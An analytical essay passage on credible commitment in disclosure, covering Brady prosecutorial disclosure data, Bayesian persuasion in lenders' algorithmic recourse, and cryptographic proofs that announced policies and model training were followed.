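Garrett and Gershowitz (2026), in *The Brady Materiality Standard*, show how often prosecutors can withhold favourable evidence without a court finding a violation. Their database covers 808 state and federal cases from 2015 to 2019 in which defendants raised Brady claims. Courts found violations in 81, or 10 percent. In more than 100 others, the court accepted that the prosecution had withheld favourable evidence but ruled that it was not material. Defendants therefore lost over half of the claims in which the court agreed that favourable evidence had been withheld. The evidence withheld in these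 losing claims included more than 20 plea agreements and, in five cases, payments to witnesses.

The 10 percent figure is the share of claims that succeed. It does not mean that prosecutors obey the rule 90 percent of the time, because a defendant can make a claim only after learning that something is missing. The Supreme Court has observed that the prosecution "alone can know what is undisclosed".

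Even when a breach comes to light, the prosecutor rarely faces consequences. Garrett, Gershowitz and Teitcher (2024), in *The Brady Database*, found that successful defendants waited an average of ten years for relief, and that courts almost never referred the responsible prosecutors to the bar for discipline. ProPublica's *Report Says Prosecutors Rarely Pay Price for Mistakes and Misconduct* describes an earlier review of several states, which identified 660 court findings from 2004 to 2008 of prosecutorial error or misconduct of any kind. Judges upheld the convictions in 527 of these cases, and oversight authorities disciplined one prosecutor.

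Many breaches are not strategic. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Two New Law Review Articles Highlight Cause and Effect of Brady Violations* summarizes research by the law professor Jennifer McAward, who classified 57 percent of violations as bad faith and 43 percent as good faith. In 51 percent of successful claims, the evidence never reached the prosecutor handling the case. Even a prosecutor who intends to follow the rule cannot disclose a police file he has never seen. The model cannot represent this problem because it treats the whole prosecution as one sender. However, Garrett and colleagues attribute most violations in their sample to prosecutors, not police.

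### Concealed evidence in exonerations

Exonerations provide a different kind of evidence about the same duty. The National Registry of Exonerations records US cases since 1989 in which officials cleared a convicted person after new evidence of innocence emerged. The table draws on the Registry's *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (2020) and *2024 Annual Report* (2025), and on figures from its report on 2025 that Levy (2026) reproduces in *April 29; National Registry*.

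| Exonerations | Number | With official misconduct | With concealed exculpatory evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2,400 on record | 2,400 | 54% | 44% |
| 2024 | 147 | 71% | 65% |
| 2025 | 97 | 72% | 57% |

The Registry later raised its count for 2024 to 158 and found misconduct in 70 percent of those cases. The Death Penalty Information Center has documented more than 200 capital convictions or death sentences that courts reversed because prosecutors had failed to disclose exculpatory evidence, according to Davis Vanguard's *More Than 600 Death Penalty Cases Overturned because of Prosecutorial Misconduct* (2026).

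Uncovering undisclosed evidence usually takes years and outside help. Sandra Hemme falsely confessed to a murder in Missouri and spent more than 43 years in prison. A court vacated her conviction after exculpatory evidence emerged that the prosecution had not disclosed when she pleaded guilty. People exonerated in 2024 had lost an average of 13.5 years. Innocence organizations or conviction integrity units, which re-examine old convictions, took part in 93 of that year's 147 exonerations. Many of these units belong to prosecutors' offices, and the Registry warns that their future is uncertain after voters elected new head prosecutors in Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston.

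The exoneration records also cast doubt on how courts apply the materiality test. In 77 percent of the rulings that found withheld evidence immaterial, all of that evidence was impeachment evidence. But officials also concealed impeachment evidence in 80 percent of the exonerations with concealment in the 2020 report (Amsterdam News, 2020). In half of the exonerations with concealment, they hid other exculpatory evidence as well, so the comparison does not show that impeachment evidence alone would have changed those verdicts.

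These percentages don't measure how often prosecutors conceal evidence in general. Concealment helps to convict innocent people, and its discovery helps to free them, so it is bound to be common among exonerations. The 57 percent for 2025 would arise if officials concealed evidence in 1 percent of prosecutions that ended in conviction and this made a later exoneration about 130 times as likely. It would also arise if they did so in 20 percent and this made exoneration about five times as likely. The cases are also not independent, since 17 of the 2024 exonerations stem from misconduct by one former Houston narcotics officer. Exoneration data can also understate concealment, because most wrongful convictions never come to light, according to Samuel Gross, the 2020 report's lead author, quoted by UC Irvine.

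### Conditions that went with better compliance

Drug sponsors who had to post trial results complied best. They had to do one thing by a deadline, and anyone could check the registry to see whether they had done it. They also needed the FDA's approval. Researchers who register a primary outcome have not complied fully, although they are just as open to inspection. Checking their compliance requires someone to compare two documents and judge whether a difference matters, and journals often publish the paper anyway.

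The Brady rule lacks most of these features. The duty depends on a prediction about the trial, the defence cannot see what has been withheld, and prosecutors are rarely penalised. These are plausible reasons for poor compliance, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate without a count of all cases where prosecutors held favourable evidence.

The data cannot show that any one condition caused better behaviour. The 2007 law followed the journals' registration policy by only two years, and companies that win drug approvals may be more careful than other sponsors. Visibility also affects the counts, because a breach in a public registry is much easier to find than one in a prosecutor's files. The fact that discrepancies were found in about a third of trials and violations in a tenth of Brady claims therefore does not mean that prosecutors follow their rule better than medical researchers do.

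## Announcing a policy before a model is trained

Laws bind drug sponsors and prosecutors, with mixed results. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a lender can instead commit itself by announcing how it will advise loan applicants before it trains the model that will score them.

The lender is the sender and the applicant is the receiver. The trained model, which Harris and colleagues call the *assessment rule*, predicts whether an applicant will repay. The lender keeps it secret to protect it from competitors and to make it harder to game. For example, a business can raise its score by paying off debt or by manipulating its records to look more profitable. The lender wants to encourage real improvements without teaching applicants how to manipulate their records, so it recommends an action to each applicant instead of publishing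 the rule. Such guidance for people who have received an unfavourable automated decision is called *algorithmic recourse*.

The state is the set of parameters that training produces. The interaction has five steps:

1. The lender and the applicant start with the same beliefs about the rule that training will produce. These reflect common knowledge, such as that a poor payment history predicts default.
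2. The lender commits to a signaling policy, which fixes how its recommendation will depend on the rule. It then trains the rule and learns the result.
3. The lender applies the policy to the rule and recommends an action.
4. The applicant updates her beliefs and takes whichever action she now thinks best.
5. The lender uses the rule to make its prediction about her.

When there are many applicants, the lender announces a method for computing a policy from each applicant's features. Harris and colleagues assume that the lender also knows what each action would cost the applicant.

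They recognise that the applicant has to believe the lender will follow its policy. They write that she will believe this in their setting because the lender commits before training. They add that the early announcement "can be seen as a form of transparency", since the lender tells the public how it will use the rule before the rule exists.

### One credit score and one action

In the paper's simplest example, the lender looks only at a credit score and approves everyone at or above a secret cutoff. Suppose an applicant has a score of 640 and could raise it by 40 points by paying off debt. There are three possibilities:

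- The cutoff is 640 or lower, and she gets the loan whatever she does. Harris and colleagues call this region H, because her score is already high enough.
- The cutoff is above 640 but no higher than 680, and she gets the loan only if she pays off the debt. This is region M.
- The cutoff is above 680, and she doesn't get the loan even if she pays. This is region L.

The applicant gets 1 if the lender approves her and −1 if it doesn't, and paying off the debt costs her *c*. Approval is worth 2 to her, so no advice could persuade her to pay if *c* were above 2. The lender gets 1 if she pays off the debt and 0 otherwise, whether or not she gets a loan, so its preferences are state-independent.

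The lender announces that it will recommend paying whenever the rule falls in M. It will also recommend paying with probability *q* when the rule falls in L or H, where paying does not change the decision. Otherwise, it will recommend doing nothing.

An applicant who hears "do nothing" can be sure that the rule is not in M, so she follows the advice. If she hears "pay" and follows it, she gains 2 − *c* if the rule is in M and loses *c* if it isn't. Let π(M) be the prior probability of M. Following the advice is worthwhile if

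π(M) × (2 − *c*) ≥ *q* × (1 − π(M)) × *c*

The lender wants *q* to be as high as possible, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so it chooses

*q* = min{π(M)(2 − *c*) / (*c*(1 − π(M))), 1}

With π(M) = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5, this is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Out of 100 equally likely rules that training might produce, 20 are in M. The lender recommends paying under all 20 and under 60 of the other 80. The applicant therefore pays off her debt with probability 0.8.

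If the lender published the rule after training, she would pay only when it was in M, which happens with probability 0.2. If the lender said nothing, she would never pay, because paying costs 0.5 and a 20 percent chance of gaining 2 is worth only 0.4.

This is the prosecutor's problem with different numbers. The applicant pays if she is at least 25 percent sure that paying will change the decision, and her prior is 20 percent. A recommendation to pay raises her belief to 20/80, or 25 percent, which is just enough for her to pay.

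Harris and colleagues show that the lender's advantage can be almost as large as its payoff allows. For instance, if *c* is 0.2 and π(M) is 0.09, the applicant pays 90 percent of the time with advice, 9 percent of the time under full disclosure, and never under silence.

### More features, more actions

A real scoring model has many parameters, so training could produce infinitely many different rules. Harris and colleagues group together rules that give the applicant the same reasons to prefer one action over another. In the credit score example, L and H form a single group, because paying off debt is equally pointless in both. The lender then has to choose only a probability *p*(*a* | *R*) of recommending each action *a* in each group *R*. If *u* is its payoff, it maximizes

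Σ *p*(*R*) × *p*(*a* | *R*) × *u*(*a*), summed over all groups and actions

subject to the usual obedience condition, with groups of rules in place of states. This is a linear program, but it can be enormous. If there are 20 features, and for each one an action that may or may not be enough to win approval, there are more than a million combinations of actions that would work.

Harris and colleagues therefore adapt a sampling method from Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*. The lender draws *K* rules at random from the prior, hides the real one among them and solves the linear program for this sample. For *m* actions, it needs

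*K* = (2/ε²) × ln(2(*m*² + 1)/δ)

rules to come within ε of its best payoff with probability at least 1 − δ. With five actions and both tolerances set at 0.05, that is about 5,600 rules, however many features the model has. In exchange, an applicant may lose up to ε on average by following the advice. Dughmi and Xu show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable for any fast algorithm that learns about the prior only by sampling and comes close to the sender's best payoff. A strictly rational applicant whom the best policy leaves indifferent might then ignore the advice.

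Harris and colleagues also ran a simulation with data on 9,282 customers who had home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on a house. They trained a model on four features, such as the share of past payments that were not delinquent. The model predicted repayment correctly for 71 percent of the customers in a test set. They computed advice for the 1,320 test customers whom the model classified correctly.

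Harris and colleagues used real customer records but invented the four actions applicants could take, one to improve each feature, and derived the costs from made-up expert comparisons. Across many combinations of costs and effects, the lender's payoff from advice was never lower than from silence or full disclosure, and on average it was much higher. The advantage grew as applicants became less certain about the rule.

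The first of these results was guaranteed, because a lender can always recommend what the applicant would do with no information, or what she would do if she knew the rule, so the best policy cannot do worse than either. The simulation shows how large the gain is, but only for simulated applicants who know the policy, trust it and apply Bayes' rule. It also centres their prior on the coefficients of the trained model, which neither side could know before training.

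### What early announcement achieves

If a lender announced a policy of vague advice only after training its model, the announcement could reveal information about the rule, just as the dean's decision to stop issuing grades after seeing the results could reveal information about them. A lender whose rule was in M could simply show the applicant the cutoff, so the applicant might infer that the rule is not in M. Perez-Richet (2014) points out in *Interim Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender who commits before learning the state avoids this problem.

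In Perez-Richet's model, the sender chooses the policy after learning the state but still has to follow it. The sender is either a high or a low type, and the receiver wants to accept only the high type. The loan example fits this model if the high type is a lender whose rule is in M and acceptance means paying off the debt. In every equilibrium, the applicant pays whenever the rule is in M, because the lender would otherwise switch to full disclosure. When the rule is not in M, she may pay with any probability from 0 to 75 percent, so overall she pays for between 20 and 80 of the 100 possible rules.

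Koessler and Skreta note that the usual definition of equilibrium permits even worse outcomes for the sender. The applicant could treat any unexpected policy as proof that the rule is not in M, and then disregard whatever the policy revealed. Perez-Richet excludes this by requiring the applicant to accept conclusive evidence. Koessler and Skreta use a stricter test. A policy fails it if some informed senders would all gain by switching to another policy, given that the receiver attributes the switch to them. When there is one receiver with two actions and the sender's preferences do not depend on the state, the sender's best policy before learning the state always passes. A lender bound to its policy could therefore wait until after training to announce it and still get 80, although this would not be guaranteed.

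Timing matters more for the sender Perez-Richet considers, who cares first about acceptance and, as a tiebreaker, about being thought a high type. If this sender chooses the policy after learning the state, only full disclosure survives the refinements that Perez-Richet favours. In the loan example, that would reduce the lender's payoff from 80 to 20.

Waiting can also hurt the sender when the receiver has more than two actions. In one of Koessler and Skreta's examples, one defendant in six is guilty, or 10 out of 60. The judge imposes two decades in prison if she is at least one-third sure of guilt, and three if she is at least two-thirds sure. A prosecutor who chooses the policy before learning who is guilty does best to group the 10 guilty defendants with 20 innocent ones. All 30 then get two decades, for an average of one decade across the 60 defendants. But a prosecutor who already knew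 the defendant was guilty would rather prove it and win three decades. The best policy that passes Koessler and Skreta's test groups the guilty with only five innocent people, and averages three-quarters of a decade. A lender that could ask for either partial or full repayment might face a similar loss.

A lender that announces a policy before training may still have relevant information, such as years of repayment data and an earlier version of the same model. A Paris School of Economics summary (2021) of Koessler and Skreta's work gives the example of a drug company that registers a trial after privately collecting data on the drug. Harris and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the lender and the applicant share the same prior. A lender only retraining an old model would not satisfy that assumption.

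### What it does not achieve

Announcing a policy before training does not bind the lender to follow it. Once training is over, the lender is in the same position as the uncommitted prosecutor. The policy requires it to recommend doing nothing in a quarter of the cases where the rule is not in M, but in those cases it would gain by recommending paying, no matter when it announced the policy. An applicant who foresees this ignores all its advice. The lender then gets nothing, although it could have had 20 by publishing the rule and proving that it was the real one.

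The table shows how many of the 100 possible rules lead the applicant to pay, depending on when the lender announces its policy and whether anything binds the lender to it. The counts use Perez-Richet's requirement that she accept conclusive evidence.

| | Lender must follow the policy | Lender can ignore the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Announced before training | 80 | 0 |
| Announced after training | 20 to 80 | 0 |

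A lender that announces its disclosure policy before training the model meets the timing condition in Harris and colleagues' argument. The argument also requires the lender to be bound to that policy, which announcing it early doesn't ensure. Medical researchers make the same kind of early announcement when they register a trial outcome before enrolling patients, and about a third of published studies report a different outcome from the one registered.

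Harris and colleagues suggest that one department of a bank may set the rule while another gives the advice. This could stop the advisers from changing the rule, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because the advisers are the ones tempted to recommend paying too often.

Breaches would also be hard to detect. Even if the rule leaked, an applicant who was told to pay when it was pointless could not show that the lender had broken its policy, because the policy allows that advice three times in four. The lender could make breaches easier to detect by removing the randomization. Suppose applicants think there is a 20 percent chance that the cutoff is above 700. The lender could announce that it will recommend paying unless the cutoff is above 700. This covers 80 of the 100 rules, including all 20 in M, so it persuades the applicant just as well. An auditor who learned the cutoff could then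 check every recommendation. Some cryptographic methods can check a rule even if it stays secret.

The lender doesn't need full credibility. Suppose it follows its policy with probability χ and otherwise always recommends paying. The most honest policy it can announce is to recommend paying only when the rule is in M. At χ = 1/4, the lender follows this policy a quarter of the time, so it still recommends paying under 60 of the 80 rules where paying is pointless. A recommendation then leaves the applicant exactly 25 percent sure, and she pays. If χ is any lower, she ignores all advice. In general, persuasion requires

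χ ≥ (*c* − 2π(M)) / (*c*(1 − π(M)))

whenever the applicant would not pay without advice.

| π(M) | Cost *c* | Pays under full disclosure | Pays under the best advice | Credibility needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 20% | 40% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 5% | 20% | 84% |
| 0.09 | 0.2 | 9% | 90% | 11% |

The lender needs the least credibility when the applicant is almost willing to pay already. In the last row, the extreme case from above, the applicant needs to be 10 percent sure before she will pay, and she starts at 9 percent. Advice also adds the most in these cases. A modest chance of enforcement could therefore be enough for some lenders, if applicants know what it is.

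### Could the lender publish how often it gives each recommendation?

Harris and colleagues don't discuss this option, but Lin and Liu's result on message frequencies suggests it could help. Because the lender's preferences are state-independent, it would have no reason to cheat if the share of its recommendations that say to pay were fixed and visible. This is an inference from a general theorem, which does not cover some of the difficulties that lending raises.

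The most serious problem is that a single rule applies to all applicants. Consider 1,000 people with a score of 640. If the cutoff is between 640 and 680, the policy recommends that all of them pay. Otherwise, it recommends that about 750 of them pay. Publishing the number of recommendations to pay in this group would therefore reveal whether paying helps, and the lender would be back to full disclosure.

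The lender could instead publish one total for applicants with many different scores. Suppose that, wherever the cutoff is, a fifth of applicants score just below it and could reach it by paying. If the same policy applies to everyone, the total is about 80 percent under every rule and reveals almost nothing about the cutoff. But someone would have to collect the recommendations and vouch for the total without releasing individual cases. Harris and colleagues assume that recommendations are private, and warn that a person who saw many of them might be able to reconstruct the model.

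As in the prosecutor's case, a correct total gives the lender no positive reason to follow its policy instead of picking applicants at random.

### Transparency about the policy and about the model

An applicant who knows the policy can work out what a recommendation implies about the rules that training might have produced. She still doesn't know the cutoff, how her features counted, or whether paying off her debt will get her the loan. In the example, there is a 75 percent chance that paying it off will make no difference. The policy also does little to help her challenge the decision, which is one purpose of the European legal provisions known as a right to explanation.

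The next table compares her average payoff with what she would get by doing nothing. In the last row, she believes the announcement but the lender ignores it.

| | Pays, out of 100 rules | Paying changes the decision | Applicant's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 20 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Advice, policy followed | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Advice, policy ignored but trusted | 100 | 20 | −0.10 |

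Harris and colleagues state that applicants are never worse off on average with the lender's best advice, which is true compared with silence. In this example they are also no better off than with silence, because the 60 pointless repayments cancel the benefit of the 20 useful ones. Compared with full disclosure, the applicant loses 0.30. The announcement can also harm her if it leads her to trust a lender that isn't bound to follow it.

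The comparison with full disclosure may be unfair if a lender would never publish its rule, or if publishing it would encourage manipulation. Society may also benefit when people pay off debt, and Harris and colleagues expect lenders will usually want to encourage behaviour that is good for society. They accept that other decision makers could use the same method to encourage harmful behaviour.

### Advice that includes the predicted result

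*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of advice that protects the applicant without revealing the model. The decision maker recommends a change to the applicant and states what the model will predict if she makes it. She already knows the model's current prediction for her, so she can compare the benefit with her own cost and do nothing if the change isn't worth it. As long as the stated prediction is true, following the advice never leaves her worse off.

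In the loan example, this protection removes the lender's power to persuade. The applicant learns whether paying would change the decision but not the cutoff itself, so she pays only when the rule is in M. The lender gets 20, the same as under full disclosure, and the applicant gains 0.30.

Vo and colleagues contrast this no-harm property with the obedience condition that Harris and colleagues use, under which applicants follow advice that is good for them on average, even if it is often bad for them in particular cases. Vo and colleagues also prove that their kind of advice can bring about any set of responses that harms nobody, provided people with the same features who receive the same explanation respond the same way. A decision maker who accepts the no-harm requirement therefore has no reason to look for other kinds of explanation.

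Some popular explanation methods do not meet the requirement. In a simulation with 100 people, Vo and colleagues tested LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simple one around a particular case. Acting on the approximation made people worse off 95 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a second approximation method based on Taylor expansions. Recommendations given with a true predicted result harmed nobody, even when the recommended changes were random.

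The decision maker can still use such advice for its own purposes. Vo and colleagues trained a credit model and its advice together, so that the advice steered simulated applicants towards changes that left the model's predictions accurate. The model scored 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 when they fixed the method of giving advice in advance. Only 84 percent of applicants followed the jointly trained advice, while all of them followed advice given by a fixed method.

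This approach also needs only a weaker form of commitment. The applicant doesn't have to know how the lender chooses its recommendations, only that the stated prediction is true. If the lender promises to approve her once she pays off her debt, she can pay it off, reapply, and see whether the lender keeps its promise. But she may never find out whether a lender followed a randomized policy.

### Revealing part of the model

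All these proposals assume that the decision maker wants to keep its model secret. Some decision makers do this to prevent errors caused by manipulation, but Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) show in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that secrecy can make decisions less accurate. In their setting, people who cannot see the current model respond to a weighted average of past ones.

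Other researchers study partial disclosure. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model in which the decision maker gradually releases information about its rule, revealing enough for qualified people to pass but not enough for unqualified people to game it.

In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), a regulator requires the decision maker to publish a set of possible models that includes the real one. People then change their features only if doing so guarantees approval under every model in the set. The decision maker can use this caution to discourage unqualified people from trying. On one artificial dataset, the decision maker's accuracy was 88.4 percent when it published only the real model, 94.5 percent with a set of two and 99.2 percent with a set of three.

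Even the decision maker was typically most accurate with an intermediate amount of secrecy. In another simulation, the burden on qualified people of guaranteeing themselves approval first fell as the set grew, then rose moderately. Hikri and Rosenfeld think this suggests that regulators could aim for a middle level of disclosure.

Cautious applicants would be a problem for the lender in Harris and colleagues' model. The lender's best policy relies on applicants paying for a 25 percent chance of changing the decision, and people who act only on guarantees would refuse. Under partial disclosure, they can also miss loans they could have gotten. Suppose the lender reveals that the cutoff is between 660 and 690, and it is really 670. An applicant who could pay to raise her score from 640 to 680 would get the loan, but she does nothing because 680 might not be enough.

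A published range does have one advantage over a randomized advice policy, which is that some applicants can catch the lender breaking its word. If the lender rejects someone with a score of 695, that person knows the real cutoff was outside the range.

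## Proving that an announced policy was followed

In the loan example, the lender is tempted to break its announced advice policy after training, and an applicant who cannot see the rule cannot detect the breach. Cryptographic tools let her check some of what the lender did without seeing the rule.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed using these tools for automated decisions by governments and companies. The goal is *procedural regularity*, which means that an organization applies the same rule to everyone, fixes it before knowing whom it will affect, and has no control over any random inputs.

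### Sealing the policy and the rule

A *cryptographic commitment* hides a message that the sender can later reveal but cannot change. Without randomization, the lender's policy recommends paying off debt unless the cutoff is above 700.

1. Before training, the lender writes the policy in a file and adds a long random number. It runs both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string called a digest. It publishes the digest somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper.
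2. It trains the model and learns the cutoff. Before advising anyone, it publishes a second digest, made from the model and a new random number.
3. It advises applicants and later decides on their loans.
4. If someone complains, the lender gives a court both files and both random numbers. The court recomputes the digests and compares them with the published ones.

A lender that announces its policy openly, as Harris and colleagues assume, can publish the policy itself in step 1, but it still needs the second digest.

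A commitment is *hiding* if nobody can work out the file from the digest. The random number is needed to ensure this. If credit scores run from 300 to 850, there are only about 550 possible cutoffs, so without the random number anyone could compute a digest for each and look for the match. A commitment is *binding* if the lender cannot find a different file and random number that give the same digest.

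Suppose training produces a cutoff of 720, and the lender tells an applicant with a score of 640 to pay. When a court opens the files, it sees that the policy required "do nothing". The lender cannot claim that its policy was always to recommend paying, because a file containing that policy would not match the first digest. Nor can it claim that the cutoff was 690, because a file containing that cutoff would not match the second. If the lender had sealed only the policy, the false claim about the cutoff would have worked.

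The lender could still refuse to open the files or claim to have lost them. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the authority could then punish the lender and assume the worst about the contents, much as a buyer does when a seller shows no certificate. A lender could also publish digests of several policies and open whichever one suits it, so the scheme needs a register that accepts only one. And the court learns the secret rule, possibly long after the applicant has paid off her debt.

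### Proofs that keep the rule secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about a sealed file is true without opening the file. An honest lender can always produce one, a dishonest lender has a negligible chance of passing the check, and the applicant learns only that the statement is true. Kroll and colleagues describe an organization that seals its policy, a person's data and the resulting decision, then proves that applying the policy to the data produces the decision. In the loan example, the lender would attach to each recommendation to pay a proof that the sealed cutoff is at most 700. An applicant who knows the policy could already infer this from the recommendation, so the proof reveals nothing new.

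*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how a seller with a secret price can give such a proof. Suppose the price can be any whole number from 0 to 7, the seller has set it at 6, and the buyer says she would pay at most 4. The seller then has to prove that the price is above 4 without revealing it.

Before hearing the buyer's offer, the seller writes 6 in binary, as 110, and commits to each digit separately. For each digit, she picks a secret exponent and raises one of two public numbers to it, *g* if the digit is 0 or *h* if it is 1. She then divides by a very large prime and publishes only the remainder. The results look equally random for both digits, which makes the commitment hiding. To pass off a 0 as a 1, she would have to express the same result as a power of both *g* and *h*. That would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, which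 is believed to be infeasible for ordinary computers when the prime is large enough.

The prices above 4 are 5, 6 and 7, or 101, 110 and 111 in binary. In each, the first digit and at least one of the other two are 1. The seller therefore proves that she knows an exponent of *h* for the first digit and for one of the other two, without revealing which. She can do this with a standard procedure, and the buyer learns only that the price is above 4. A lender could prove in the same way that its cutoff is above a rejected applicant's score. Canetti and colleagues say their examples need so little computing power that they could run on a smartwatch.

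A general theorem covers any mechanism, meaning any rule that turns what people report into an outcome. The designer can commit fully to a mechanism, prove in advance that it has chosen properties, and prove that each outcome came from it, without disclosing the mechanism to anyone. The guarantee depends on certain computational problems being hard and on nobody having enormous computing power, and it has a tiny probability of failing.

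One of those properties could be obedience, which means that following a recommendation is in the recipient's interest. Canetti and colleagues mention that an earlier version of their paper let a principal recommend actions to several players while proving only obedience and fair randomization. A lender might likewise keep its advice policy secret and prove that it is obedient, though the applicant would have to accept the prior used in the proof. For example, the lender can prove that its policy is obedient if the rule has a 20 percent chance of being in M, the region where paying off the debt changes the decision, but this does not prove that 20 percent is the right figure.

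### Why randomized advice needs a shared draw

The lender's original policy recommends paying whenever the rule is in M, and 75 percent of the time otherwise, when paying is pointless. A single recommendation to pay is consistent with this policy under every possible rule. The lender could therefore rerun its random number generator whenever the result was "do nothing" without the recommendation revealing it. One extra try would raise the 75 percent to 94, and two would raise it to 98. Someone who later inspected the program would still find the correct probability in it.

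To prevent this, neither side can be allowed to control the draw. Canetti and colleagues give a method for a seller who charges a random amount without revealing the odds. Adapted to the loan example, it has four steps:

1. The lender seals a number *x* from 0 to 3.
2. The applicant, who cannot see *x*, sends a number *y* from 0 to 3.
3. The draw is the remainder when *x* + *y* is divided by 4. The lender recommends paying if the rule is in M or the draw is 0, 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends doing nothing.
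4. The lender proves that its recommendation follows from the sealed rule, the sealed *x* and the applicant's *y*.

If either party picks its number at random, all four draws are equally likely. The lender cannot try again, because it sealed *x* before it saw *y*.

The lender must never open *x*, because the advice only works if the applicant does not know the draw. If she knew *x* was 3 and heard "pay", she could be sure the rule was in M. If she knew *x* was 0, 1 or 2, she would learn nothing from "pay", because the lender would say it under every rule. Her belief would stay at 20 percent, below the 25 percent she needs, and she would not pay. Overall, she would pay 5 percent of the time instead of 80 percent. A public draw with dice or numbered balls, which Kroll and colleagues suggest for lotteries, would therefore ruin the lender's advice. Best and Quigley's seller avoids the problem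 by hiding his coin until the customer has decided.

Kroll and colleagues suggest that applicants enter a random number on the application form, which the organization combines with a value it sealed much earlier. They warn that an organization able to predict its random numbers could reorder its cases so that each one gets a convenient number. It could also abandon a case after an unwelcome draw and blame a computer fault, so an unanswered request has to count as a breach.

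### Proving how the model was trained

A lender could follow its policy and still cheat through its choice of rule. If it set the cutoff at 690 by hand, it would recommend paying under the policy without randomization, even though paying would only raise an applicant's score from 640 to 680. A *proof of training* can rule this out by showing that the sealed model came from a declared procedure applied to sealed data. Training often involves random choices too, and these need the same protection as the random draw in the advice. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), such proofs do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

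Proofs take much longer to make than to check. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the prover has to redo the model's calculations in a form of exact arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for, and account for every intermediate value. To prove one step of fine-tuning (further training) on a model with 7 billion parameters, the prover works through one layer at a time and allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total.

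The table gives some of the costs that Xia and colleagues collected. A token is a word or part of a word. The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| What the proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a 2,048-token prompt | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| Generating text | 124 million | 0.34 seconds per token at best |
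| Generating text | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token |
| One step of fine-tuning a small add-on to the model | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Score on a 512-token test | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| Score on a 512-token test | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

A fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times longer to prove than to run. At these speeds, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours. Some methods save time by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model with a protocol that reveals only the values along a path through the network. The full proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. The lighter protocol takes milliseconds, but its proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for the full proof.

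Proving the whole training of a large language model is still impractical, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). An earlier system needed about 15 minutes per training iteration even for VGG-11, a much smaller image-recognition network. Liang and colleagues therefore prove how the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The trainer seals the model, the auditor then chooses the test data, and the trainer proves the model's score. The last two rows of the table show the proving time for the model's main operations. This time does not depend on how long training lasted, but the proof does not show which data or procedure the trainer used.

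A lender's proofs could require far less computation, because credit models can be tiny by comparison. The model in Harris and colleagues' simulation used four features. Most early proofs of training were for simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees, and *ZKBoost* (2026) extends such proofs to XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

### Auditors and the duty to explain

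A lender could instead open its files to an outside auditor, who can look for problems that nobody thought to specify in advance. For instance, the auditor can compare approval rates between groups or ask why the lender retrained its model. But the auditor can also leak confidential information. Canetti and colleagues retell the story of Goethe, who left a secret minimum price for a poem with his lawyer. The lawyer told the publisher, who could then offer exactly that price.

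Without a shared draw, an auditor can detect a manipulated probability only across many cases. Suppose she examines 100 cases where paying was pointless and finds that the lender recommended paying in 80 of them. An honest lender would reach 80 or more about 15 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of manipulation. If she found 8,000 out of 10,000, chance would no longer be a believable explanation.

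The law can also require the lender to explain its decision to the applicant. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes a ruling about an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the company responsible for such a check must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand how it used her data, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

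The court added that it could be appropriate to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A rejected loan applicant might then learn whether another 40 points would have been enough. Like the advice that Vo and colleagues propose, this explanation could take away much of the lender's power to persuade, even if the lender could prove that it had followed its policy perfectly.

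The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, as Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) reports. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the borrower can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation and a review of the decision, according to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*.

An explanation is also a message from an interested sender. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out that a bank has an incentive to give a rejected applicant an explanation she cannot contest, and could use one model for its decisions and another for its explanations. Their system makes the bank seal a single model and prove that it computed each explanation from that model by a fixed method. For small neural networks, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to make and 0.12 seconds to check.

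| Breach | Proof with each recommendation | Outside auditor with access to the files | Duty to explain decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender rewrites its policy after training | Detects it if the lender sealed or published the policy first | Detects it only with a dated copy or digest | Unlikely to detect it |
| The advice contradicts the rule and the policy | Detects it in every case | Detects it in the cases she examines | May detect it if the explanation is truthful |
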